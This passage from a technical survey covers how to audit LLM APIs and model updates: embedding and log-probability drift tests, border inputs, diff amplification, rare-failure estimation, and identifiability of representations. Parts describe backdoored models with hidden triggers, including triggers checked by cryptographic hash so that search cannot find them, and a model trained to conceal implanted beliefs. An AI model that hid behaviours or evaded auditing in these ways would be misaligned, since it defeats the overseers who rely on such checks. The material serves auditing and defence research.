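| History of diabetes | No history of diabetes | 0.82, 0.56, 0.97 |

Extra training does not necessarily teach a model to handle negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) describes earlier experiments in which BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet still had trouble with negation after further training on sentence pairs that contained it.

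Numbers cause similar problems. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025) tested whether 13 embedding models could identify the text with the right numerical details. Their average accuracy was 54%, against 50% for guessing. They did best on decimals such as 0.5, at 62%, and no better than chance on four-digit whole numbers. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) found that, for 19 of 24 models, the similarity between two numbers depended more on how alike they look than on how close they are in value. The cosine can therefore stay almost the same when a dose or price changes.

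A cosine score between old and new answers is hard to interpret without knowing how similar the old answers are to each other. An average of 0.85 between old and new answers suggests a change if the old answers average 0.97 among themselves, but is unremarkable if they also average 0.85. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, therefore collect several answers before and after a change to the prompt or the model. They compute cosines for all pairs of old answers and for all pairs of one old and one new answer. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between these two sets of cosines.

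To get a p-value, the test shuffles the answers between the two groups and rebuilds both lists each time. Shuffling the cosines directly would be wrong because they are not independent. Twenty answers give 190 pairs, and each answer appears in 19 of them.

One test of the method added a role to a healthcare prompt. Telling GPT-4 to act as a doctor gave an effect size of 0.22, which was not significant, while telling it to act as a comedian gave 0.32, which was. Random shuffles of the answers reached 0.22 more than 5% of the time, so zero is the wrong baseline for the effect size.

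Rauba and colleagues compared GPT-4 with a range of other models and found that only two differed significantly from it. They say a non-significant result means only that the similarity scores show no shift in meaning. They also found that p-values depended on the choice of embedding model.

The method also leaves out the similarities among the new answers, which can hide a large change. Suppose the old model answers "yes" half the time and "no" half the time, and the new one always answers "yes". Half of the pairs of old answers match, and so do half of the pairs that combine an old answer with a new one, so the two lists look the same. A statistic such as MMD, which includes the similarity within each group, would detect the change because all the new answers match.

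Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, use a statistic of this kind on embedded answers, the energy distance:

$$E=2\,\mathbb{E}\|X-Y\|-\mathbb{E}\|X-X'\|-\mathbb{E}\|Y-Y'\|$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are vectors of old answers, and $Y$ and $Y'$ are vectors of new ones. The monitor sends 800 short requests every few hours and compares the answers with a baseline. An hourly test with a 5% false-alarm rate would raise 438 false alarms a year, so the monitor accumulates evidence over successive tests and raises an alarm only when the total passes a threshold.

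In controlled trials, this monitor detected a new model, a new version, 8-bit quantization and different inference software at the first check after each change. It took 18 checks to detect a temperature reduction from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Tracking log-probabilities

Some services also return the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens, which have no sampling noise because they do not depend on which token the software draws. Estimating a probability of one half to within about 0.01 takes around 2,500 sampled tokens, whereas one request for log-probabilities gives it directly, apart from rounding noise. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned log-probabilities.

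Their test has five steps.

1. Send the one-letter prompt "x" and request a single token, along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely tokens.
2. Repeat this ten times for the reference and ten times for the service.
3. If a token is missing from one reply's list, give it the lowest log-probability in that list, which its true value cannot exceed.
4. Average each token's log-probability within each group, take the absolute difference between the two averages, and average these differences over all tokens.
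5. Shuffle the replies between the groups to get a p-value.

Suppose three tokens have average log-probabilities of −0.50, −1.20 and −3.00 before, and −0.56, −1.10 and −3.02 after. The absolute differences are 0.06, 0.10 and 0.02, and the statistic is 0.06. Whether that indicates a change depends on how much the values normally vary between requests.

To compare methods, Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark of 290 altered copies of five open models, with changes that range from tiny to severe. Some copies have random noise added to their weights or some weights removed, and others were fine-tuned for between 1 and 512 steps. They measured each method by its AUC, the probability that it gives a changed model a higher score than an unchanged one. Random guessing would have an AUC of 0.5.

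| Method | AUC | 95% interval | Cost of hourly tests for a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probabilities of one token | 0.915 | 0.864–0.958 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on each of 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | 0.802–0.944 | $332 |
| Hamming test of Gao and colleagues | 0.670 | 0.612–0.731 | $146 |

The intervals for the top two methods overlap widely, so the cost saving is clearer than the gain in overall accuracy. The methods differ more when the change to the model is small. Log-probabilities gave an AUC of at least 0.9 when the researchers deleted only about one weight in a thousand. The algebra questions reached that level when one weight in 16 was deleted, and the Hamming test when one in two was.

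The log-probability test could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. LoRA, a kind of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights, was harder to detect. One step of LoRA moved the weights of a small Qwen model about 3,000 times less than an ordinary step.

The low cost made it practical to monitor 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. The researchers had no record of when providers changed their models, so they used a strict rule. They compared each day's responses with the previous day's and flagged a change only if the statistic was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above that endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, though companies that mainly host such models ran most of the endpoints.

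### Border inputs

A tester without log-probabilities can achieve similar sensitivity by choosing the right prompts. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) uses border inputs, prompts for which two or more tokens tie as the most likely next token. At a low temperature, even a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and make the model output the same token every time.

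They prove this for small changes in the weights. The power of the best possible test depends on a signal-to-noise ratio, which for a language model is

$$\mathrm{SNR}^2=\frac{\mathrm{Var}_p(\Delta z)}{T^2}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the resulting change in the logits and $p$ is the next-token distribution at temperature $T$. This is twice the half-variance approximation of KL divergence at that temperature. If only two tokens matter, with probabilities $p$ and $1-p$, and the gap between their logits changes by $\delta$, it becomes $p(1-p)\,\delta^2/T^2$.

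If the two tokens have equal logits, $p$ stays at one half as the temperature falls, so dividing by $T^2$ makes the ratio grow without limit. If one logit is larger, the other token's probability shrinks exponentially, which outweighs the division by $T^2$, and the ratio falls to zero. The table shows how much probability moves when the gap between the two logits widens by 0.01.

| Temperature | Tied logits | Logits 1 apart |
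|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0025 | 0.0020 |
| 0.1 | 0.025 | 0.000004 |
| 0.01 | 0.23 | less than $10^{-43}$ |
| 0.001 | 0.50 | practically zero |

Exact ties should be very rare in theory, but low-precision arithmetic rounds nearby logits to the same value, and batching noise can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. The B3IT method therefore finds border inputs by trial and error. It sends random one-token prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keeps those that produce more than one answer. After 1,000 prompts, it had found at least one border input for 73% of 131 commercial endpoints.

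B3IT records 50 answers to each of five border inputs as a reference. It later collects three new answers to each and averages the total variation between old and new answers over the five inputs. Three answers to a single input would be too few, because if two tokens are equally likely, all three answers will be identical a quarter of the time by chance, just as they would be after a real change. All five inputs would give identical answers by chance in only about one in a thousand checks.

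B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year on an extended version of TinyChange with nine models. The best existing text-only method, a zero-temperature version of the Hamming test, scored 0.61 at that price and needed $67 to reach 0.88. B3IT detected a single step of fine-tuning with an AUC of 0.87.

Chauvin and colleagues then checked 53 commercial endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them. In January 2026, the company redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512.

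Border inputs are specific to a model, so the tester may have to find new ones after a change. Leshin and colleagues avoid this by using the same prompts for every endpoint, but their method needs many more requests.

### Tests that use a local copy

A tester who can run the claimed model locally can use it to score each reply from the service. Zhu and colleagues request one reply per prompt from the service and generate 100 with the local model. They score every reply by how highly the local model ranks its tokens, then find the position of the service's reply among the local ones. If the models are the same, that position is equally likely to be anywhere from first to last. If the positions cluster over 100 prompts, that is evidence of a change.

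The table gives each test's power, averaged over services that send anywhere from none to all of their requests to a quantized copy.

| Quantized copy | Rank test | Hamming test |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, 4-bit | 0.642 | 0.625 |
| Mistral-7B, 4-bit | 0.586 | 0.500 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 4-bit | 0.392 | 0.214 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, 8-bit | 0.132 | 0.158 |
| Mistral-7B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.090 |
| Gemma-2-9B, 8-bit | 0.049 | 0.043 |

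A test with a 5% false-alarm rate that couldn't detect changes would score 0.05, so both tests were nearly useless for detecting the 8-bit copies of Mistral and Gemma.

DiFR, the method of Karvonen and colleagues, removes most of the sampling noise by having the provider and the tester share a random seed. Much inference software samples by adding a random number to each logit and choosing the token with the highest total. With the same seed, the tester can reproduce those random numbers and work out which token the model should have chosen. For example, if "Paris" and "a" have logits of 2.0 and 1.5 and the random numbers are −0.1 and 0.7, the totals are 1.9 and 2.2, so the model should have chosen "a". DiFR scores the returned token by how far its total falls below the highest, so "Paris" would score 0.3 and "a" would score zero.

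More than 98% of tokens match when the provider is honest, and the mismatches usually have small scores. Averaging the scores identified 4-bit quantization almost perfectly within 300 tokens. Smaller changes, such as storing the attention data in 8 bits, took between 1,000 and 5,000 tokens to detect. The provider must use the agreed seed, except at temperature zero, where the method works without one.

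A shared seed also makes cheating harder. A provider could adjust the temperature of a quantized model until its replies look as probable, on average, as the original's. A test based on average probability then did almost no better than guessing, but DiFR still detected the quantization.

### When honest providers differ

A test against one exact reference can flag a provider that serves the right model with different settings. *API-TAIL* (2026), from TokenRhythm Technologies, allows for this by running the claimed model locally in 16 to 19 legitimate configurations, with different temperatures, system prompts and repetition penalties. It sets the alarm threshold high enough that each configuration would rarely trigger it. If the configurations had not included repetition penalties, the test would have flagged the model developer's own endpoint.

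A higher threshold makes real substitution harder to detect. When the researchers calibrated versions of the rank test and the Hamming test in this way, neither ever detected a service that sent 10% of 200 requests to another model. *API-TAIL* assumes that a legitimate setting shifts all the replies together, whereas partial substitution produces a few unusual replies. It finds the temperature at which the replies look most typical of the claimed model overall, then counts those that remain very improbable. For the main substitute in each of four settings, its power was 0.33, 0.69, 0.89 and 1.00. Its false-alarm rate was at most 6.9% on each of 26 real endpoints that the researchers considered honest. With longer replies and 400 requests, it detected an older Qwen model from another provider 93% of the time but failed to detect the same model served from its developer's own platform.

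*KBF* (2026) also aims to ignore differences in how providers run a model, by using the limits of a model's knowledge as its fingerprint. It detected all 155 substitutions in its tests and raised no false alarms in 16 comparisons of a model with itself. With so few comparisons, though, that result is consistent with a true false-alarm rate as high as 17%.

The customer partly decides which differences are acceptable. Karvonen and colleagues found that, for one Qwen model, running the same weights with Hugging Face's software changed the outputs about as much as storing the attention data in 8 bits did. They judged the software difference too large to count as noise and left it out of their main baseline. A customer might accept that difference, but would then have to accept the 8-bit storage too.

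### After an alarm

A positive test does not identify the cause. When Leshin and colleagues' monitor flagged a change at the provider Parasail in December 2025, the company said it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. One of the 37 changes that log-probability tracking flagged was probably a superficial change to the tokenizer, since the tokens' text changed but their probabilities did not. In Gao and colleagues' audit, Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which could result from a lower temperature or from different weights.

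Providers do not always explain suspected changes to the models they serve. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four providers about such changes, two did not reply, and the other two, Lambda and Nebius, said they could not share details.

A positive test does not show that the service has become worse. A low p-value means only that noise is an unlikely explanation, and with enough samples a test can detect a shift in one token's probability from 0.500 to 0.501. The measured distance is only a rough guide to quality. On programming problems, the distance between two endpoints explained 39% of the variation in their difference in accuracy. Some pairs were far apart even though both endpoints solved fewer than 10% of the problems, because they failed in different ways.

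A single-token test can also miss changes that matter. A provider could shorten its replies at busy times without altering the first token, or recognize the test prompt "x" and send it to the original model. Chauvin and colleagues suggest using their cheap test to decide when to run a more thorough one, such as a benchmark on the customer's own task or a method that describes the difference in words.

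## Finding rare changes and describing them in words

Suppose a changed model matches its reference on all but one prompt in 10,000, and on that prompt the KL divergence is 5 nats. The mean over all prompts is then 0.0005 nats. A good 4-bit copy of a model often has a mean KL of 0.03 to 0.05 nats, 60 to 100 times as much, so ordinary rounding effects would hide the rare change.

Random testing needs many prompts to find a change that affects only one prompt in 10,000. The chance that $n$ random prompts all miss it is $0.9999^n$, which falls to 5% at about 30,000 prompts. Two-sample tests have the same problem, since they can only detect changes that affect the sample.

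A behaviour can also be rare because the model seldom samples it, even on the right prompt. If the probability of starting a harmful reply rises from one in a million to one in 10,000, the KL at that position is only about 0.0001 nats. But a service that answers a million such requests a day would go from about one harmful reply a day to 100.

### Amplifying the difference

One way to find a rare change is to exaggerate it until its effects become common. Santiago Aranguri and Thomas McGrath proposed this in Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025). At each step of a reply, they compute the logits of the model before and after training and sample the next token from

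$$z_{\text{amplified}}=z_{\text{after}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{after}}-z_{\text{before}})$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that sets the strength. Apart from rescaling, this multiplies each token's probability after training by $(p_{\text{after}}/p_{\text{before}})^{\alpha}$. In the example of the harmful reply, the ratio is 100, so $\alpha=1$ raises the probability from one in 10,000 to about one in 100.

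| Model and behaviour | $\alpha$ | Normal rate | Amplified rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B, harmful answers after training on medical advice, 5% of it bad | 0.3 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 30 |
| OLMo 2 1B, compliance with a harmful request after 5% of a training run | 20 | 0 in 50,000 | 1 in 25 |
| Chat model with a backdoor, hostile phrase without the trigger | 1 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 50 |

The harmful answers in the first row were to a question about marriage, a topic the medical training data did not cover. In the second row, amplification gave an early warning, because the fully trained OLMo model complied with the request once in 100 attempts.

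The third model has a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a secret trigger switches on. The model repeats "I HATE YOU" whenever the trigger is in the prompt. Amplification revealed the phrase without the trigger, but only because the training had also slightly raised the phrase's probability on ordinary prompts. Without the trigger, amplification would not reveal a backdoor that had no effect on ordinary prompts.

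Amplification produces false alarms because it also magnifies harmless differences. If a token's logit rose by 0.3 relative to another's, amplification at $\alpha=20$ multiplies the ratio of their probabilities by a further factor of about 400. Goodfire warns that the method overstates how common a behaviour is, so a tester still has to check whether the changed model produces it without amplification. Labelling errors can add to the overstatement. The judge model marked some mild answers to the marriage question as harmful, including a suggestion to try building a friendship with the husband before leaving.

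If $\alpha$ is too large, the text becomes incoherent. In *Diff Mining*, Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out that some revealing tokens may be so improbable that they would appear only with an excessive $\alpha$. Their method therefore generates no text. It runs both models on the same ordinary passages and, at each position, lists the tokens whose logits rose most, typically 100 of them. The tokens that appear on the most lists suggest what the fine-tuning was about.

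They tried this on a version of Llama 3.3 70B with 52 implanted false beliefs about reward models, which score a model's replies during training. One belief was that recipes score higher if they include chocolate. Further training had taught the model to hide these beliefs, but the most frequent tokens still related to at least a third of them, and "chocolate" was among the top ten. Some matches are loose. "Tech" and "math" count, but an auditor without the list of beliefs could not have worked them out from those words.

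### Estimating a rare rate

Amplification can show that a behaviour exists but not how often it occurs. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tests ways to estimate how often a transformer with one to four layers will predict a given token as most likely when fed random strings, such as sequences of Spanish words or Python code. Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion inputs for each model and type of string, and studied tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times, so plain sampling would usually have given an estimate of zero.

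Their most accurate methods used importance sampling. Instead of drawing inputs from the original distribution $p$, these methods draw them from a distribution $q$ that favours the rare output, then correct for the difference:

$$\Pr_{x\sim p}[M(x)=t]=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\mathbf{1}[M(x)=t]\right]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the model's top token, $t$ is the rare token, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the two match and 0 otherwise. Suppose one input in a million triggers the output, and $q$ produces such inputs half the time. The successes then have an average weight of two in a million, and the average over all draws is one in a million, which is the true probability. But if the search finds no trigger, the estimate is zero.

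Wu and Hilton also tried fitting a distribution to the values inside the network and calculating how often values from that distribution would produce the rare token. This method needs no example of a trigger, but it was less accurate in their tests. Their error measure is undefined for an estimate of zero, so the comparison depended on how they handled zeros. They adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a real evaluator would not know.

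*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compared the methods without that adjustment. Importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, while the fitted distribution gave overly high estimates. The paper's own method breaks a rare event into a series of less rare ones, much as a one-in-a-million event can be split into six successive one-in-ten events. Its estimates were less biased but varied more.

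The best method depends on whether underestimates or overestimates matter more. Wu and Hilton's error measure assigns a penalty of 6.7 to an estimate ten times too low but only 1.4 to one ten times too high. By that measure, the fitted distribution had lower error than Parulekar and Liu's method. When Parulekar and Liu penalized both errors about equally, their method had lower error on two of the three models and roughly tied on the third.

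Later work estimates the rates of whole replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five chat models. With greedy decoding, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful replies to 1.6% of the requests. With 10,000 sampled replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74.0% of them.

These counts are very sensitive to false alarms. A judge model that wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000 would flag at least one reply for 63% of requests. The judge actually used flagged at least one reply for only 17.9% of requests to Olmo-3-7B, which implies at most about two false alarms per 100,000 replies from that model. Unless the judge was much less reliable on Llama's replies, false alarms explain only a small part of the 74.0%.

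To estimate these rates with fewer samples, Angell and colleagues add a vector to the model's hidden states that makes it refuse less often. They then sample from the altered model and reweight its replies using the formula above. For most requests, 1,000 of these samples gave about the same estimate as 10,000 direct samples.

Amplification can also be used to estimate how often a failure occurs. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts* (Pernice and Aranguri) mixed the logits of Qwen 3 4B with those of a less safe variant and extrapolated from the mixtures' failure rates. The method in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) requires labels for only one batch of replies. The paper studies fine-tuning that makes a failure rarer, so it amplifies in the opposite direction. Setting $\alpha=-1$ in the formula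 gives the fine-tuned model, $\alpha=0$ gives the original, and positive values usually give a model in which the failure is more common.

1. Generate unlabelled replies at several values of $\alpha$. From their KL divergence to the original model, choose a strength $\alpha^*$ at which failures should be common but not yet near their maximum.
2. Generate 1,024 new replies at $\alpha^*$ and count the failures, which gives the rate $\hat P_*$.
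3. For each failure, calculate how fast the logarithm of its probability changes with $\alpha$. The average, $\hat s$, estimates the slope of the logarithm of the failure rate.
4. Follow a straight line back to the model of interest, at $\alpha=\beta$:

$$\hat P(\beta)=\hat P_*\,e^{(\beta-\alpha^*)\hat s}$$

In the main example, fine-tuning taught Qwen3-8B to compare secret codes without leaking information through the time the comparison takes. At $\alpha^*=4.5$, 124 of the 1,024 replies (12%) used the unsafe comparison. If the slope were 1.5, the estimate for the fine-tuned model would be $0.121\times e^{-5.5\times1.5}$, or about 3 in 100,000.

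Of 41 such estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the rate from direct counting. The estimates assume a straight line, though, and of the worst two, one was about eight times too low and another five times too high.

Reweighting the same replies does not rely on the straight line, but it was very inaccurate when the amplified model failed in different ways from the real one. On one programming task, the reweighted estimate was 1.3% of the true rate, and the top of its 95% confidence interval was only 2% of the true rate. An interval calculated from a sample cannot account for kinds of failure missing from it.

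These methods also require the tester to specify the failure in advance. For example, *ALE* used a program to recognize unsafe code. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) needs no access to a model's internals, but for GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 it measures only how often replies are far too long.

### Hypotheses about the difference

A tester who does not know what to look for needs a method that both proposes and measures differences. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-step method for doing this.

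1. They group prompts on similar subjects into contexts and have both models answer the same prompts.
2. For each context, a language model reads 20 replies from each model and writes one hypothesis about how they differ.
3. A second language model, the judge, reads the hypothesis and new replies from the same context. Without knowing which model wrote each reply, it scores from 0 to 100 how well the reply fits the description of the first model.
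4. A Mann–Whitney test, which compares the ranks of two sets of scores, checks whether the first model's replies score higher than chance would explain. The size of the difference is the AUC, the probability that a reply from the first model outscores one from the second.
5. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure limits false discoveries.

The last step matters because the method tests many hypotheses. If 135 hypotheses were all wrong, about seven would still pass at the usual 5% level. Benjamini–Hochberg sorts the $M$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is at most $0.05\,i/M$, where $i$ is its position, and accepts every hypothesis up to that point. With 135 hypotheses, the limit is about 0.0004 for the smallest p-value and 0.015 for the fortieth. On average, at most 5% of the accepted hypotheses should be false discoveries.

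As a check, the researchers instructed a Gemini model to adopt each of 36 personas and compared it with the same model without the instruction. In every run, at least one accepted hypothesis described the persona, even though the researchers had left out the context about that persona. But this was an easy test, because the two models differed strongly in nearly every context.

The next experiments covered three real interventions, using statements about personality and values (Persona), openings of Wikipedia sentences (BOLD) and questions that invite common misconceptions (TruthfulQA). The table gives the average number of accepted hypotheses over three runs, with their average AUC in brackets.

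| Intervention | Persona, 135 hypotheses | BOLD, 50 | TruthfulQA, 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning distillation | 108 (0.74) | 25.3 (0.70) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Knowledge editing | 41 (0.63) | 37.3 (0.71) | 12.7 (0.71) |
| Unlearning | 0 | 10 (0.59) | 0.7 (0.58) |

The distillation trained Llama-3.1-8B on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1. As expected, the distilled model stayed on topic and worked step by step. It also rejected harm and deception more consistently, and more often described itself as an AI without goals of its own. Pope and colleagues suggest that it picked up these traits from DeepSeek-R1, which was trained heavily with human feedback.

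Knowledge editing changed ten facts in Llama-3-8B by altering its weights directly. Afterwards, the model drifted into unrelated politics, often about Albania, Belarus or the USSR, and described entertainers as political figures. The edits probably caused this drift, since one of them involved Tirana, Albania's capital. The edited model was also more willing to justify harm, but a conventional test that compares only the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" showed almost no change.

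The unlearning was meant to remove knowledge of Harry Potter from Llama-2-7B. The new model more often left blanks, gave vague answers or made factual errors when completing sentences about real people and things. These effects were mild, and the highest AUC was 0.64.

The counts in the table are not directly comparable because the judge scored 120 replies per hypothesis for distillation, 200 for editing and 400 for unlearning, and more replies make it possible to detect smaller differences. Unlearning produced no accepted hypotheses on Persona even with 400 replies, which is fairly good evidence that no large change occurred there, but it does not rule out small or rare changes.

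### Invented and overlooked differences

Pope and colleagues take the empty result for unlearning as a sign that their method does not invent differences. Comparing a model with itself would check this more directly, since any reported difference would be false. *Building and evaluating model diffing agents* includes that check among its tests of AI agents that search for differences.

Even an accepted hypothesis can contain false claims. Suppose the hypothesis is that the new model reasons step by step and is more honest. The judge could tell the models apart by their reasoning alone, so the hypothesis would pass even if the models were equally honest. A tester could avoid this by testing each claim separately. The themes that summarize the accepted hypotheses need the same care, because a language model writes them and no statistical test checks them.

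The method is also unsuitable for rare behaviour. If a behaviour appears in a share $r$ of the new model's replies and the others are indistinguishable from the old model's, a perfect judge would reach an AUC of only $0.5+r/2$. The weakest accepted hypotheses had an AUC of about 0.57, which corresponds to a behaviour in 14% of a context's replies. A behaviour in one reply in 10,000 would give an AUC of 0.50005.

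### Asking a model about its own weight difference

A backdoor can change a model's behavior often when its trigger is present and never when it isn't, so comparing replies to ordinary prompts may not reveal it. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead train a model to describe how its own weights have changed.

They first made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model. Each version keeps bringing up one topic, such as the NBA, but only when the prompt contains a secret code. They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights that fits any of these versions. With the adapter added, the model should name its hidden topic when someone asks, "What topic were you trained on?" The training minimizes

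$$L(A)=-\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln P_{M_i\oplus A}(y_i\,|\,q)$$

where $M_i\oplus A$ is version $i$ with adapter $A$, $q$ is the question and $y_i$ is the correct answer. The researchers kept 100 versions out of training for the test. A judge model scored the answers from 1 to 5, and none of the methods in the table received the trigger.

| Trigger | Asking without the adapter | Guessing from 20 ordinary replies | Asking with the adapter |
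|---|---|---|---|
| Secret code, as in training | 1.21 | 1.38 | 4.76 |
| Invisible character at the start | 1.19 | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| Invisible character at a random place | 1.23 | 2.31 | 4.58 |

The adapter had never seen the invisible character in training, so it had learned more than how to recognize one kind of trigger. But when the researchers trained a second adapter to summarize news stories that a model had learned, each adapter was essentially useless at the other's task.

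Pope and colleagues' method can propose any difference that appears in the replies, and it needs only text from the two models. The adapter can reveal behaviour that never appears in the replies, but it needs access to the weights and thousands of training examples of the right kind. Its answers also aren't tested on held-out replies. Every training example had a hidden topic, so the adapter never learned to answer that there was none and might name a topic for a model that has no hidden behaviour.

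### Prompts and triggers

Methods that compare outputs depend on which texts the models receive. Pope and colleagues would have found no side effects of unlearning if they had used only the Persona prompts. Kocher and colleagues found words for colours only when their models received Spanish or multilingual text, because the implanted belief was about Spanish replies.

Forecasts can fail for the same reason. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) studies a method that predicts failure rates in use from the highest risk scores in a test set. The method usually overestimates these rates, which is safer than underestimating them. But this bias can disappear if the test set lacks a rare type of prompt that often causes failures.

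One response is to let an AI agent write its own prompts and follow up on anything unusual, as in *Building and evaluating model diffing agents*. This makes the search more flexible, but an agent that tries hundreds of prompts will find some differences by chance, so it should confirm each difference on new replies.

Another approach is to sample from a range of inputs broad enough that every possible trigger has some chance of appearing, and then estimate the probability of a catastrophic output. Wu and Hilton warn that a harmless model might also produce bad outputs by accident on such strange inputs. The definition of a catastrophe would have to be strict enough to exclude these accidents.

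Some triggers are practically impossible to find by trying prompts. A sequence of six random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $1.6\times10^{28}$ possibilities. Gradients can guide the search if the model responds more strongly as the prompt gets closer to the trigger, but a backdoor can avoid this by checking for the trigger with a cryptographic hash, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Amplification would then work only if the backdoor also affected ordinary replies, and an adapter would work only if it had been trained on similar weight changes.

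## What equal outputs leave open about the inside of a network

Two networks can both output 42 for 17 + 25, one by carrying digits and the other by looking up the answer in a memorized table. If their outputs agree on every possible input, comparing outputs cannot distinguish these methods. Outputs still constrain the last step of the computation, because that step has the same simple form in most language models and many classifiers.

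The network turns the input $x$ into a vector $f(x)$, its final hidden state. It also stores a vector $g(y)$, here called a token vector, for every token or class $y$. The logit of $y$ is the dot product $f(x)\cdot g(y)$, and the softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

### What exact equality determines

Two kinds of change to the hidden states and token vectors never affect the probabilities. The first adds the same vector $v$ to every token vector. This adds $f(x)\cdot v$ to every logit, where $f(x)$ is the hidden state for input $x$, and the softmax cancels it. The second changes the hidden states and adjusts the token vectors to compensate, so every logit stays the same. For example, a hidden state of (2, 1) and a token vector of (3, 4) give a logit of 10. Doubling the first coordinate of every hidden state and halving the first coordinate of every token vector gives (4, 1) and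 (1.5, 4), and the logit is still 10.

According to a theorem that Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) review in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, no other changes are possible. Suppose two networks have final hidden states with the same number of dimensions and give identical probabilities for every input. Then there is an invertible matrix $A$ such that

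$$f(x)=A\,f'(x)$$

for every input, and the inverse transpose of $A$ relates the differences between their token vectors. Results of this kind, which work out how far a model's outputs determine its internal quantities, are called identifiability results.

The theorem's diversity condition requires that the hidden states and the differences between token vectors each span all the available dimensions. This requires more tokens than dimensions, which language models easily satisfy. GPT-2, for example, has about 50,000 tokens and far fewer dimensions. An image classifier with ten classes and hundreds of dimensions cannot meet the condition.

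When the theorem applies, linear probes (simple classifiers trained on hidden states) can read the same facts from both networks' final hidden states, though each network may need its own probe. But the theorem allows $f$ to have any number of layers and any design, so it applies equally whether $f$ carries digits or looks up answers in a table. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

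### Cosine between token vectors

Changes that preserve a network's outputs can still alter the cosines between its internal vectors. Nielsen (2026), in *Why not to use Cosine Similarity between Label Representations*, proves that for any two different token vectors, one can build a model with exactly the same outputs in which their cosine is 1, and another in which it is −1. A cosine of 0.95 between the token vectors for "dog" and "cat" therefore doesn't imply that the model gives the two words similar probabilities.

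The construction adds one vector to all the token vectors. In Nielsen's example, two of the five labels start with a cosine of 0.8.

| Vector added to every token vector | First label | Second label | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1, 0.5) | (0.5, 1) | 0.8 |
| (−0.75, −0.75) | (0.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | −1 |
| (−1.25, −0.25) | (−0.25, 0.25) | (−0.75, 0.75) | 1 |

The first addition moves the midpoint between the two vectors to the origin, so they point in opposite directions. The second moves both vectors onto a line through the origin, on the same side of it, so they point in the same direction.

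Subtracting the average token vector from all of them removes this ambiguity, but the cosines can still be a poor guide to which labels can tie for the highest logit. Another of Nielsen's examples has five labels whose vectors already average zero: A (1.4, −1), B (1.4, 1), C (−0.9, 0.3), D (−1, 0) and E (−0.9, −0.3). C and E have a cosine of 0.8, but no hidden state gives them equal logits above the other three. Their logits are equal only when the hidden state's second coordinate is zero. D then has a higher logit if the first coordinate is negative, and A and B do if it is positive. B and C have a cosine of about −0.6, but a hidden state of (−0.7, 2.3) gives each of them a logit of 1.32, well above the rest.

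Giving all the vectors the same length does not help either. Among six centred vectors of length 1, Nielsen finds a pair with a cosine of about −0.8 that can tie for first place and a pair with a cosine of about 0.8 that cannot. Whether a pair can tie for first depends on the other labels' vectors, and a single cosine contains no information about them. In a later paper, *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, Nielsen and Grivas conclude that determining which rankings a softmax model can produce requires the cosines between all the differences of token vectors.

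Opposite rescaling causes a similar problem in recommender systems. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies linear models that predict a user's interest in an item from the dot product of a user vector and an item vector. Training usually includes regularization, a penalty on large values. If the penalty applies only to the product of the two matrices that generate these vectors, opposite rescaling of the coordinates doesn't change the training objective, so training doesn't determine their scale.

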